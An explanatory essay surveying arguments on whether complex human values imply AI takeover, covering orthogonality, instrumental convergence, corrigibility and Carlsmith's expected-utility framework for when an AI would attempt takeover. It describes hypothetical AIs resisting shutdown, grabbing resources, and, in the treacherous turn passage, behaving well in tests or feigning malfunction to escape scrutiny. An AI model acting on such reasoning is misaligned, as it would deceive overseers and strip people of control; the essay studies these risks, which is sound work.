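# Does the complexity of human values imply AI takeover?

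## What value complexity, instrumental convergence and takeover mean

Concern about catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often rests on two arguments. The first is that human values are too complicated and too sensitive to error for anyone to give them to a machine exactly. The second is that an agent with almost any goal has reason to gain power. People who discuss AI risk often treat the two as one argument. Whether people's inability to state their values exactly implies that a powerful AI would seize control depends on several intermediate steps, and on a few terms that writers in the field do not all use in the same way.

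### Goals and utility functions

Both arguments are about agents. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), describes an artificial agent, very roughly, as an AI system that has goals in the external world and beliefs about it, and that does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. A chatbot that only answers questions is hardly an agent in this sense. It becomes more of one when a developer builds it into a larger program that accepts an objective in ordinary language, makes a plan, carries it out and adjusts it based on the results. In this debate, saying that an AI "wants" something means that it behaves in this goal-directed way, whether or not it feels anything.

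A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means. Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gives filing a tax return as an example of an instrumental goal. Hardly anyone values a completed return for itself. People file to avoid trouble that would get in the way of most other things they want.

A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009) used the idea to deal with conflicting goals, because a robot that values both chess and checkers needs some way to weigh one against the other. When an action's outcomes are uncertain, the agent calculates its expected utility by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results.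 Suppose a commuter rates arriving on time at 1, arriving late at 0.6 and not arriving at 0. The train is on time seven days in ten and does not run on the other three. The bus always runs but is always late. The train then has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, against 0.6 for the bus, so a commuter who maximises expected utility takes the train.

Omohundro argues that an advanced AI would behave like this because agents that don't are open to exploitation. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and energy and ending up no better off by their own standards. He expects a system that can examine and rewrite itself to find and remove such faults. Tarsney also models agents as maximisers of expected utility, but he calls this a substantive assumption and is sceptical of arguments that the risk of exploitation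 would force agents to behave this way. The assumption constrains only how an agent pursues its goals, whatever they are.

### The orthogonality thesis

That last point is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, go together with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. For example, a first-rate accountant can keep the books for a hospital or a smuggling ring, and the skill itself doesn't determine which.

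Bostrom adds some caveats to the orthogonality thesis. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory to hold complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long. He also argues that the thesis could be true even if there were objective moral truths that would move any fully rational being to act on them, because an agent could plan very well and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them.

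The thesis is about what is possible, not about which goals an actual AI is likely to have or how hard it would be to give an AI the goals its makers intend. Bostrom guesses that it is probably technically easier to build a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) that cares only about calculating the decimals of pi than one that cares about human welfare. His reason is that what humans care about is complex.

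### Complexity and fragility

Complexity of value is the claim that what people value has no short description. If it had one, building a well-disposed AI might be easy, even though ill-disposed ones would still be possible. *Complexity of value*, an entry on the AI alignment research website Alignment Forum, puts the claim in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. The letters "ab" repeated a million times have low complexity, since a one-line program prints them. For a million letters picked at random, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the letters themselves.

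The main intuitive support for value complexity is the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people seem to value for their own sake, including life, health, happiness, truth, beauty, friendship, fairness, freedom, adventure, a good reputation and many others. The Alignment Forum entry argues against shortening the list by, for example, treating freedom as only a means to happiness. A system that cared only about happiness, and had little influence over the world, might give people more freedom, since freer people are often happier. With more power, it could produce more happiness in other ways, such as by creating a large number of brains set to maximum happiness, and it would stop promoting freedom. The entry concedes that none of this settles the matter, because a definite answer needs a worked-out theory of what moral claims are about.

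A more everyday example is a family leaving notes for a house-sitter. The family writes about the cat's medicine and the bins, but not that the house-sitter should keep the cat out of the oven or shouldn't sell the piano. A complete list of such instructions would have no obvious end.

Fragility of value is the different claim that pushing the world as far as possible towards what slightly wrong values rank highest produces a future worth little by the right ones. The usual reference is Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009). *Complexity of value*, a wiki page on LessWrong, the discussion forum where much of this debate took place, compares the problem to dialling a phone number. Getting nine of the ten digits right does not connect the caller to someone who is 90% similar to a friend. Similarly, an AI with every human value except novelty might fill the future with people replaying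 a single excellent experience for ever. The Alignment Forum entry supposes that an exact specification of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes. An AI with 950 of them might achieve none of the value rather than 95% of it, because the missing bytes might be the ones requiring that somebody be conscious to enjoy the result.

Complexity is about how long a description is, and fragility is about how much an error in it matters. A telephone number is short but fragile, since one wrong digit reaches a stranger. A novel has hundreds of thousands of characters, yet a single misprint barely affects the reader. Because either property can occur without the other, evidence that human values are complex is not by itself evidence that they are fragile. The literature sometimes conflates the two. For example, the Alignment Forum entry lists fragility as one of three propositions that would together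 establish complexity of value. The other two are that values contain many independent facts and that no simple principle can stand in for them.

### Misalignment and takeover

An AI is misaligned when its goals differ from those that humans intended or want. Published definitions apply the word to different things, and the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) lists three of them in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales apply it to goals that are undesirable from a human perspective, and Joe Carlsmith to unintended behaviour that arises from problems with a system's objectives. Leonard Dung applies it to a model whose goals, values or objective function differ from those its makers want it to have.

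None of these definitions sets a minimum size for the error. Thorstad gives the example of a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea. That system is technically misaligned, and so is one that gives no weight to human survival. Readers therefore learn very little from the claim that an AI "will be misaligned" unless the author also says by how much.

From here on, takeover means that one or more AI systems gain control over humanity's future that humans did not grant and cannot take back. A house-sitter who has the run of a house for a month hasn't taken it over, because the owners agreed to the arrangement and can end it. Changing the locks and transferring the deed would be a takeover. An AI could acquire money, computing power or influence, even against its makers' wishes, without taking over.

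### Instrumental convergence

The second argument begins with a chess-playing robot. In his talk, Omohundro claimed that such a robot, if sufficiently powerful and not very carefully designed, would resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and try to steal resources. These behaviors follow from the goal of playing chess and enough ability to foresee the effects of its actions, even if nobody gave the robot a wish to do them.

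The paper behind the talk, Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in conference proceedings in 2008, generalises from the robot to "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design". Its list of drives runs as follows:

- Systems will model their own operation and improve themselves, because a better algorithm pays off in every later decision.
- They will clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions, so that future versions of the system know what to serve.
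- They will approximate the rational agent of economics, to avoid the kind of loss that the circular traveller suffers.
- They will protect the utility function from modification, and the system that measures utility from corruption. A robot whose goal was a high number in its internal register of games won could simply raise the number and stop playing; one whose goal was winning actual games would have no use for that trick.
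- They will protect themselves, since a robot that someone has destroyed plays no more chess.
- They will acquire resources (space, time, energy and matter) and use them efficiently.

Omohundro defines drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", so the list describes defaults that designers might override. He also allows exceptions. For instance, a system might delete part of its utility function to save storage, or add a taste for retribution to deter an enemy.

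Bostrom adopted the underlying idea but dropped the word "drive", which he found misleading because it suggests an urge that people feel and sometimes resist, whereas people file taxes without feeling one. He lists five instrumental goals: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. He qualifies most of them. For example, an agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little use for more knowledge of its own, and an agent without an easy way to gather resources may find the effort not worthwhile.

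Most later authors cite his general statement, the instrumental convergence thesis. He writes that some instrumental values are convergent, in the sense that attaining them "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many different final goals and in many different situations, "implying" that these values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He thus infers a prediction about what agents will do from a claim about what is useful to them. Thorstad calls the claim Goal Realization and the prediction Goal Pursuit, because he thinks that the prediction needs an argument of its own.

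Later authors tend to group the items on both lists under the heading of power. Tarsney explains that an agent that continues to exist has at least some power to pursue its goals, and that resources, information and greater intelligence all add to that power.

### The argument as a chain

Authors set out the path from here to catastrophe in different ways. Carlsmith's version, as Thorstad reports it, has six premises about the period up to 2070. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents; there will be strong incentives to build them; aligned ones will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; some of the misaligned ones will seek power over humans in high-impact ways; the problem will grow until humanity is wholly disempowered; and this will be an existential catastrophe. The complexity of human values is not among the six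 premises, though somebody might offer it as a reason for the third. A chain that does start from complexity looks like this:

1. Human values are complex.
2. The goals of an advanced AI will therefore be at least somewhat wrong.
3. For an AI with wrong goals, power is useful.
4. The AI therefore seeks power, to the point of attempting takeover.
5. The attempt succeeds.
6. The result is very bad by human standards.

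Complexity of value enters the argument at step 2. If a description of what people want has to contain many independent facts, the writer has many chances to leave one out. The Alignment Forum entry applies this point to training. It argues that factual reasoning has a simple core (prefer hypotheses that are simpler and that fit the evidence), so a system that learns to answer some factual questions well can go on to answer very different ones. If values have no such core, good behaviour on training cases gives much less assurance about unfamiliar ones.

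Steps 3 and 4 belong to instrumental convergence. Step 3 corresponds to the half of Bostrom's sentence about usefulness, and step 4 to the half about pursuit. However, step 4 requires an agent to pursue enough power to amount to takeover, while Bostrom's sentence doesn't specify how much power an agent would pursue.

Step 5 is about capability. Whether an AI could overcome human resistance depends on how capable it is, how many other systems oppose it and what precautions people have taken. Neither the complexity of human values nor the usefulness of power determines these factors.

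At step 6, fragility is a reason to expect that a world arranged to suit the AI's slightly wrong goals would contain little that humans care about. Tarsney points out that one might instead count the loss of human control as a catastrophe in itself, whatever the AI did afterwards. Or one might expect the AI to do harm in keeping its power, if the surest way to keep it were to kill or enslave the people who could threaten it.

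## The view that wrong values lead to takeover by default

The best-known defenders of the full argument from complex values to takeover are Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, of which Soares is president. The argument linking values to power developed gradually. Two early essays by Yudkowsky that are often cited for it are about what humans value, and they contain very little argument that AI would seize control.

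### Two essays about human values

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) is a thought experiment about an elderly woman inside a burning building. Her son uses a wheelchair and can't go in after her, but he has a device called an Outcome Pump. The pump has no mind. It contains a small time machine that resets time unless the outcome the user specifies occurs. The user can also set a different chance of a reset for each outcome. For example, if the pump resets 99% of heads and 1% of tails when a fair coin is tossed, the odds shift from 1:1 to 99:1 in favour of tails.

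The pump can't take instructions in English, so the son gives it a photograph of his mother and sets it to make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, which satisfies the instruction. If he forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck instead. Each patch covers one case, and the son cares about far more than he could list in advance: his mother's health, whether the rescue traumatises her, whether the family dog dies fetching help. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". He accepts that a person's judgments have a finite description, but not that it is short.

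The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, meant to stop it from upsetting people. Any outcome in which the user presses the button gets a huge negative score. As the son reaches for it, a burning beam falls and kills him. The pump avoids the penalty whether he is content or dies before he can press the button. This is the closest the essay comes to describing takeover, because a process that steers towards an outcome has removed the one person who could object. But the pump doesn't act to preserve itself and gains no lasting control over anyone.

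In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note saying that the example isn't about an AI. He objected to people citing the essay as proof that he or MIRI once expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. He wrote that his point was how much information those values contain, which affects how much a developer has to get an AI to want. Matthew Barnett and others dispute what the early writings predicted. Some confusion is understandable, since *Value is complex and fragile*, a 2012 retelling for newcomers, presented the Outcome Pump as a more accurate picture of advanced AI than an obliging butler.

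*Value is Fragile* argues that the future would be nearly worthless without "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". (Metamorals are, roughly, the standards people use to revise their morals.) Yudkowsky gives examples of minds that lack one part of human values. One lacks boredom and replays a single excellent experience for ever. Another has pleasant feelings but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything, so it enjoys the sense of having made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A third makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure that such a mind is possible. He claims that more than one omission would ruin the future by itself, but not that every omission would.

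Yudkowsky thinks most possible minds would lack the human desire for variety, which he regards as a quirk of evolution. Trying new things is useful to any intelligent mind, but he argues that this justifies only a limited amount of exploring. Someone new to a town who wants the best possible dinner every night should try a number of restaurants, pick the best and eat there from then on. People want variety even when they know the alternatives are worse.

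None of this explains how such a mind would come to be in charge. Yudkowsky assumes that some set of goals already shapes the future and asks how valuable that future would be. His warning against letting go of the steering wheel also applies to people who willingly hand over the future to make room for alien minds. A mind with every human value except boredom would presumably share human objections to killing and coercion. It isn't obvious that it would seize control, even if giving it control would turn out badly.

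### How the claims came together

By 2013 MIRI was presenting the claims about values and the claim about power as parts of one outlook. Its *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) lists orthogonality, convergent instrumental goals, complexity and fragility as separate theses. The remaining thesis, the intelligence explosion, is that a sufficiently capable AI could improve its own algorithms, or buy or steal computing power, and use the gains to keep improving itself until it became very intelligent.

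MIRI explains that an AI could harm people without disliking them, because "you are made of atoms it can use for something else". But an agent can have a final preference against doing any particular thing, so an AI that loved people wouldn't take them apart for their atoms. The instrumental incentive to gather resources is therefore dangerous only in an AI without the right kind of concern, and the complexity of human values is a reason to expect that concern to be missing. A preference for a varied civilisation of conscious beings who lead interesting lives takes a lot of information to describe, so a superintelligence with a randomly generated utility function is very unlikely to have it.

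That is a good argument about random utility functions, but no developer would choose one at random. For an AI whose makers have tried to give it good goals, MIRI relies on fragility. Its first lemma is that a collection of good-sounding goals will lead to a bad outcome. For example, an AI whose goal is to make people happy will turn their pleasure centres up to the maximum. MIRI prefers what Bostrom calls indirect normativity, in which the AI works out what people would want if they knew what it knows and had thought their values through. The second lemma is that a well-disposed AI is possible but takes a lot of extra work, partly because its goals would have to survive perhaps a billion rounds of self-modification.

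Takeover doesn't appear in either lemma. A reader can construct an argument for it from the theses, in which an intelligence explosion gives an AI the ability to take over and convergent goals give it the motive. But MIRI doesn't separately argue here that an AI with nearly right goals would seize control. The pleasure-centre example could just as easily involve an AI that people had voluntarily put in charge.

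Bostrom laid out more of the argument a year later in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a chapter titled "Is the default outcome doom?" He argues that an AI far enough ahead of every rival, human or machine, would gain what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, enough to do as it likes with the world. Orthogonality means that its intelligence doesn't guarantee it will care about people. And because of instrumental convergence, even an AI whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi has reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove possible threats. People might be among those threats, and they are certainly made of matter the AI could use.

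Bostrom states this view more cautiously than many people who cite him. He claims to see only the outlines of an argument. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, a reconstruction from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, therefore presents his thesis as the claim that catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion.

The AI in the pi example is dangerous because its goal leaves people out altogether, and it would be just as dangerous if human values were simple. Complexity matters more when the makers of an AI have tried to include human welfare and made a mistake. In a commentary on the book for IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), the philosopher John Danaher explains Bostrom's view that many failures would be benign, but that an AI with a decisive strategic advantage could turn even a minor error in its goals into a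 disaster. One way is perverse instantiation, in which the AI satisfies the wording of its goal by means that its makers would hate.

Bostrom argues that testing might not reveal an AI's wrong values, because of what he calls the treacherous turn. He imagines a period in which smarter self-driving cars have fewer accidents and smarter military robots cause less collateral damage, so people come to trust that smarter machines are safer. Then a much more capable AI behaves perfectly in its tests, and its makers release it. When it is strong enough, it starts to rearrange the world to suit its goals. It may have cooperated only so that people would let it survive. An AI might even deliberately malfunction in some reassuring way and accept being shut down, if it expects its makers to build a successor that has similar goals and that they trust more.

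The turn can begin without deceit. Suppose an AI's final goal is to make its sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can do this only by being helpful and making money. Later it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would be more reliable. Its goal hasn't changed, but it now has more ways to achieve it. The case is like the burning building, except that the AI has reason to hide its idea for as long as people could stop it. The danger comes from a mistake in the goal together with an incentive to gain power, so the sponsor example illustrates the supposed link better than the pi calculator does.

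### Two routes to safety

Yudkowsky drew a tighter connection between wrong values and takeover in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, which he introduced as "a poorly organized list of individual rants" about why artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with a human breadth of ability or more, will kill everyone. The edition on MIRI's website has the same list with a newer opening. In item 24, the most relevant here, Yudkowsky separates two approaches to alignment.

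In the first approach, developers build what he calls a Sovereign. It wants exactly what people would want on full reflection, so it can safely run everything without letting anyone stop it. In the second, they build a corrigible AI, which lets the people responsible for it correct it or shut it down. Its goals may be wrong in places, but those people can fix them.

Yudkowsky thinks both approaches fail. Human values are too complicated to teach to a Sovereign on the first attempt. A corrigible AI doesn't need to have those values, but it has to act against incentives that come with almost any goal, including the incentive to avoid being switched off. Yudkowsky compares training a highly capable AI to be corrigible with training a system that has mastered arithmetic to answer that 222 + 222 = 555. The system might give that answer in training, but everything else it has learned points to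 444, and he expects the exception to break down on unfamiliar problems. MIRI's researchers tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to cause the shutdown, though other researchers are more hopeful about corrigibility.

The argument is hard to answer because the usual reply to each half assumes the other half is false. People told that human values are too complex to specify often reply that an AI with imperfect values would be fine as long as someone could correct it. People told that an AI would resist correction reply that one with good values wouldn't need any. Yudkowsky complains that switching between these two approaches lets people confuse themselves about whether alignment is difficult at all.

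The first half depends on more than complexity. Engineers regularly get complicated things right, usually after getting them wrong. Yudkowsky says that people could probably solve the problem with a century and unlimited retries, and that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future they could build an aligned superintelligence in about six months. On his account, complexity is fatal because the first serious failure kills everyone. But a failure kills everyone only if an AI with wrong goals takes over, and it would take over because it seeks power, not because human values are complex. If a flawed Sovereign let people correct it, they could try again. Instrumental convergence therefore matters on both routes, while complexity matters only on the first.

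It is also unclear how accurate the AI's values have to be. Yudkowsky says he isn't asking for exact human values. He would settle for an AI that carried out a task large enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI, with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. A goal system could be wrong about almost everything and still meet that standard. He demands exact values of the Sovereign because human values are fragile and nobody could correct an AI that would shape the entire future. Those reasons don't explain why it should be too hard to build an AI that merely leaves survivors.

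Orthogonality doesn't explain it either, since the thesis concerns only which goals are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that discussions of AI risk sometimes treat orthogonality as evidence that a hostile AI is likely. Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting bad goals are mostly about training. Developers train an AI by scoring its outputs and adjusting it to score better, which doesn't ensure that it will care about what the score measures. His main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured only the spread of an organism's genes, yet it produced people who use contraception.

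A second difficulty is that human raters make predictable mistakes, so an AI that learned to maximise their ratings perfectly would learn to exploit those mistakes, or to deceive or replace the raters. A third is that experience doesn't correct wrong goals as it does mistaken beliefs. An AI that misjudges how a bridge will behave finds out when the bridge falls, but an AI with the wrong goal may do well on every test and encounter nothing that corrects the goal. Yudkowsky therefore expects an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour does.

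The evolution example doesn't depend on complex values. Yudkowsky points out that evolution selected for an exact and very simple target, and people still didn't come to pursue it. If he is right about training, a short description of human values would help less than one might hope, because developers still wouldn't know how to make an AI want what it described. He does rely on a weaker form of the complexity claim when he argues, along the lines of the Alignment Forum entry on complexity, that alignment has no simple core for training to find.

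### The 2025 version

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the case for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. A review on the blog Astral Codex Ten describes three parts: the basic case that AI is dangerous, a story about how a disaster might happen, and a discussion of what to do. MIRI's communications team assembled an online supplement that answers common questions.

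The argument begins with how companies train AI. Engineers adjust a vast number of internal numbers little by little until the system's outputs score well. They don't specify what the system will want, and nobody knows in detail what most of those numbers do. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the preferences that emerge to be complicated, hard to foresee and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". The 2007 essay is about the complexity of what the son wants, and this argument adds that what the AI wants is also complex.

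The other half of the argument is that very few preferences are best met by leaving humans in charge. MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 5* lists some of the objections that Yudkowsky and Soares answer in the book, including that a superintelligence would want people as trading partners, or that the universe is big enough for it to leave them alone. Their answers are largely about efficiency. Suppose an AI wants a great many of some object that people have never heard of. It could trade with humans for their labour, but it could get more of the objects by using the same land, energy and materials to run more efficient machines. It wouldn't have to be hostile to do this. The reasoning assumes that the AI pursues the best result available to it and can get that result easily. An AI that was content with less, or that faced a serious risk of losing, might not try to take over.

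The complexity of human values now plays a fairly modest part in the argument. It makes an AI unlikely to share our values by luck, since two complicated sets of preferences rarely coincide when nothing forces them to. But the argument depends mostly on the claims that training doesn't give developers control over what an AI wants, and that humans are an obstacle to most things it might want. A critic who rejected the complexity of human values would still have to answer both claims.

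The fragility of value has also become less central to the argument. Some readers ask why it would matter if AIs with interests of their own inherited the future, a question close to the one behind *Value is Fragile*. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in MIRI's *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* that the topic doesn't seem important for their book's core argument. They still believe that rushing to build superintelligence would ruin the hopes of people who look forward to a future with many kinds of minds. But they also expect it to kill everyone now alive, which would be bad even if the AI's civilisation turned out to be valuable.

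*Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the book's title is bolder than its argument. According to the review, Yudkowsky and Soares defend the conditional claim that if someone builds an AI that is orders of magnitude better than humans at everything, it will have seriously misaligned preferences and will kill everyone. The review adds that they give only vague reasons why current safety research won't prevent this. The restatement is useful because it includes two conditions that the title lacks, neither of which is established by the complexity of human values. The AI has to be vastly more capable than people, and its preferences have to be seriously wrong.

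### Whether a superintelligence would keep a foolish goal

All of these versions assume that an AI could be intelligent enough to overpower humanity and still keep a goal as pointless as making paperclips. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that this relies on two meanings of "intelligent". They reduce the case to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, which they take to be about general intelligence, meaning the full range of human mental abilities at a higher level. The second is the orthogonality thesis, which they take to be about instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given end. They accept each premise on its own reading, but argue that the two then don't form a valid argument.

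Müller and Cannon think that using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout doesn't solve the problem. People with general intelligence can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them for ethical reasons, so a generally superintelligent AI should be able to do the same. If the AI has only instrumental intelligence, it is hard to see why it would be dangerous. A chess program can play superbly with no information about its power supply. Müller and Cannon compare such an AI to a foot soldier, who works out how to carry out his orders. A general has to keep reconsidering what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

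An AI that threatened humanity would need to be more like the general. But Müller and Cannon see no reason why an AI that can take such a wide view wouldn't also ask whether its goal is worth having. They imagine a Go-playing system that realises it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances, yet can't realise that some things are more important than winning at Go.

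If Müller and Cannon are right, the argument fails at step 2 for the most capable systems. It would hardly matter that humans can't write down their values, because the AI could work out better goals for itself. Müller and Cannon still accept that a highly capable instrumental system could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly, and they say they may have missed a better argument.

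Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent AI could reflect on its final goal, but argues that it could judge other goals only by its present one. A paperclip maximiser that considers devoting itself to ecosystems instead will ask which choice leads to more paperclips, and will nearly always decide to keep its present goal.

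Häggström allows for exceptions. For example, a stronger AI might threaten to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it can find unless the maximiser adopts the new goal, and offer to preserve a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The maximiser would then rewrite its goal, because doing so would leave more paperclips in existence.

He treats the Go player the same way. It can consider the thought that killing everyone has negative utility. If "utility" means success by the system's own goal, the thought is false, and a more intelligent system is better at rejecting false thoughts. If "utility" means something independent of the goal, such as the world's balance of pleasure over suffering, the system may agree that killing everyone would reduce it and still kill everyone, because it cares only about Go. Yudkowsky's 2024 note relies on the same distinction between knowing what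 people value and wanting it.

Häggström accepts that most of his reply would fail if there were an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover it, and knowing it would make the agent act on it. He doubts that all three conditions hold but gives the combination some probability, which lowers the risk from AI without removing it. He puts the risk of an AI-related existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at around 10%. Even an objective morality might not protect people. If it required maximizing pleasure, an AI that obeyed it would have reason to replace human brains with something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

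His reply works well for an AI with a fixed final goal. Such an AI can learn that an off switch matters just by knowing about the world, but it would need some other goal by which to judge its final goal worthless. Advanced AIs may not have fixed final goals, though, and Häggström admits that his assumption that they can is somewhat circular. He also doubts whether humans have final goals, since people try out one aim after another and are easily influenced.

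Following a suggestion from the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong, Häggström describes an AI's goal as a point that moves around a space of possible goals. According to the orthogonality thesis, the point could come to rest almost anywhere. If there is a true morality that compels every intelligent agent, it can come to rest in only one place. Häggström leaves open the possibility that there are a limited number of resting places. Developers would then have to start the AI close enough to a good one for its own reflection to take it there, but they wouldn't have to specify the right goal exactly.

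## The view that the incentive to take over does not depend on value complexity

Even if developers started an AI close enough to good goals for its values to turn out nearly right, it might still have a reason to take control. An AI with badly wrong values might also have a reason not to. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith, 2024) argues that the usual case for catastrophe depends heavily on assuming that an AI could take over the world very easily. How far the AI's values differ from human ones is a separate question, and it matters more in some circumstances than in others.

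Carlsmith separates three questions about a superintelligence with slightly wrong values. What would it do with the world after taking over? Would it have an incentive to try to take over if it could do so very easily, by many different methods? Would it have an incentive to try if takeover were difficult or risky?

Yudkowsky's essay on fragility is mostly about the first question. Carlsmith thinks fragility is largely irrelevant to whether the AI would attempt an easy takeover. It becomes relevant when takeover is hard, because the AI may dislike the future humans would build as much as humans would dislike the AI's. In both cases, the complexity of human values is less directly relevant than fragility, since it doesn't determine what an AI with wrong values would do.

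### What makes an attempt rational

An AI has to meet several conditions before its incentives matter. It has to make plans and carry them through, and takeover has to be among the plans it considers. It also has to care about outcomes in the world, over a period long enough to gain power and then use it. Taking over the world wouldn't help someone who wants a coffee within five minutes, because it would take longer than that.

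Carlsmith expects companies to build AIs that meet most of these conditions, because the same features make a good assistant or employee. He is less sure about the time horizon. Many useful tasks are short, and he sees no strong commercial reason to build an AI that cares about the whole future. But people might also give an AI longer tasks, such as helping a company grow over five years or managing a pension. Training could also produce a longer horizon by accident, for example if an AI understood "harmless" to include preventing harm centuries from now.

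An AI that meets all the conditions still has to prefer its best takeover plan to its best benign option. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith illustrates the choice with an employee who is thinking of hacking her company's payment system. She could steal about $10 million, and she thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it. He compares the options using five factors:

- **Satisfaction without takeover** is how much the AI values its best benign option. For the employee, this is how happy she is with her job and salary.
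- **Ambition** is how much the AI values the situation it would be in after a successful takeover, leaving aside what it did to get there. The employee would have $10 million, but she would have to spend it in another country under a false name.
- **Inhibition** is how much the AI objects to the things it would have to do on the way. The employee would have to lie and steal.
- **Chance of success** is the AI's own estimate of whether its plan would work.
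- **Aversion to failure** is how much the AI wants to avoid trying and failing. If the employee can't get into the payment system and nobody notices, she loses very little. Prison would be much worse.

Instrumental convergence is mainly a claim about ambition. Other factors can outweigh the usefulness of control, a point close to Thorstad's complaint about Bostrom's thesis. Carlsmith admits that some of his earlier work was too vague about this.

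### The trade-off in numbers

The calculation that sends the commuter to the train also works here. As an illustration, let *T* be the value to the AI of having taken over, *I* the disvalue of what it must do to get there, *F* the value of failing, *B* the value of the best benign option, and *p* the chance of success. An AI that maximises expected utility attempts takeover if:

*p*(*T* − *I*) + (1 − *p*)*F* > *B*

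Here *T* is 1, and an outcome that contains nothing the AI wants is 0. The figures below are invented and show how confident the AI would have to be.

| Best benign option (*B*) | Inhibition (*I*) | Failure (*F*) | The AI attempts takeover if *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 | 0 | above 99% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | above 1% |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0 | never high enough |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 | above about 1.02% |
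| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | above 50% |
| 0.5 | 0 | −1 | above 75% |

Both AIs in the first two rows would gain something from ruling the world. The first already expects 99% of what it could get by taking over, so a 1% risk of failure is enough to deter it. The second expects almost nothing from a human-run future, so it would attempt a takeover even with a very low chance of success.

A weak inhibition affects the two AIs just as unevenly. An inhibition worth 2% of the prize rules out takeover for the satisfied AI even if success is certain, because 0.98 is less than 0.99. For the dissatisfied AI, it raises the required chance of success by only 0.02 percentage points. Small flaws in an AI's scruples therefore matter much less if the AI is also fairly content.

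The last two rows show the effect of making failure worse. A value of 0 might mean that people shut the AI down and it achieves nothing. A value of −1 might mean that they retrain it to work against its old goal, which it considers as bad as success is good. An AI that would accept a 50% chance of success if failure were worth 0 would need a 75% chance if failure were worth −1.

Developers can therefore reduce the danger without giving an AI perfect values. Carlsmith distinguishes motivation control, which shapes what an AI wants, from option control, which shapes what it can do and what happens if it tries to take over. Societies prevent crime in both ways, by teaching children that stealing is wrong and by fitting locks. Few people would be safe with unlimited power, but this rarely endangers others because almost no one has it.

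The formula leaves out the possibility of waiting. An AI that declines to attempt takeover at 30% odds may cooperate for a few years and make an attempt when the odds reach 90%, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Its best benign option today then includes the value of a better chance later. A high *B* is reassuring if the AI is content with the human-run future, but much less so if it is waiting for better odds.

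### When takeover is very easy

Carlsmith uses the five factors to restate the argument he finds in Bostrom and Yudkowsky. If an AI is so capable that almost any takeover plan would work, it can ignore how bad failure would be, because *p* is close to 1. It can also choose from a great many plans, so it can probably find one that its inhibitions allow. The only remaining condition is that *T* is greater than *B*, by any margin.

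*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* describes Bostrom's example of an AI told to make at least one paperclip. The AI makes the paperclip, then takes over the world so that it can check its work repeatedly and make spares. The goal needs hardly any resources, but takeover makes success very slightly more certain and has no downside for the AI. Carlsmith thinks the silliness of the example shows how "free" Bostrom imagines takeover to be. If the attempt carried even a 1% chance that people would shut the AI down and destroy its paperclip, it would be much less appealing, because an AI already 99.9% sure of its paperclip would be lowering its chance of success to 99%.

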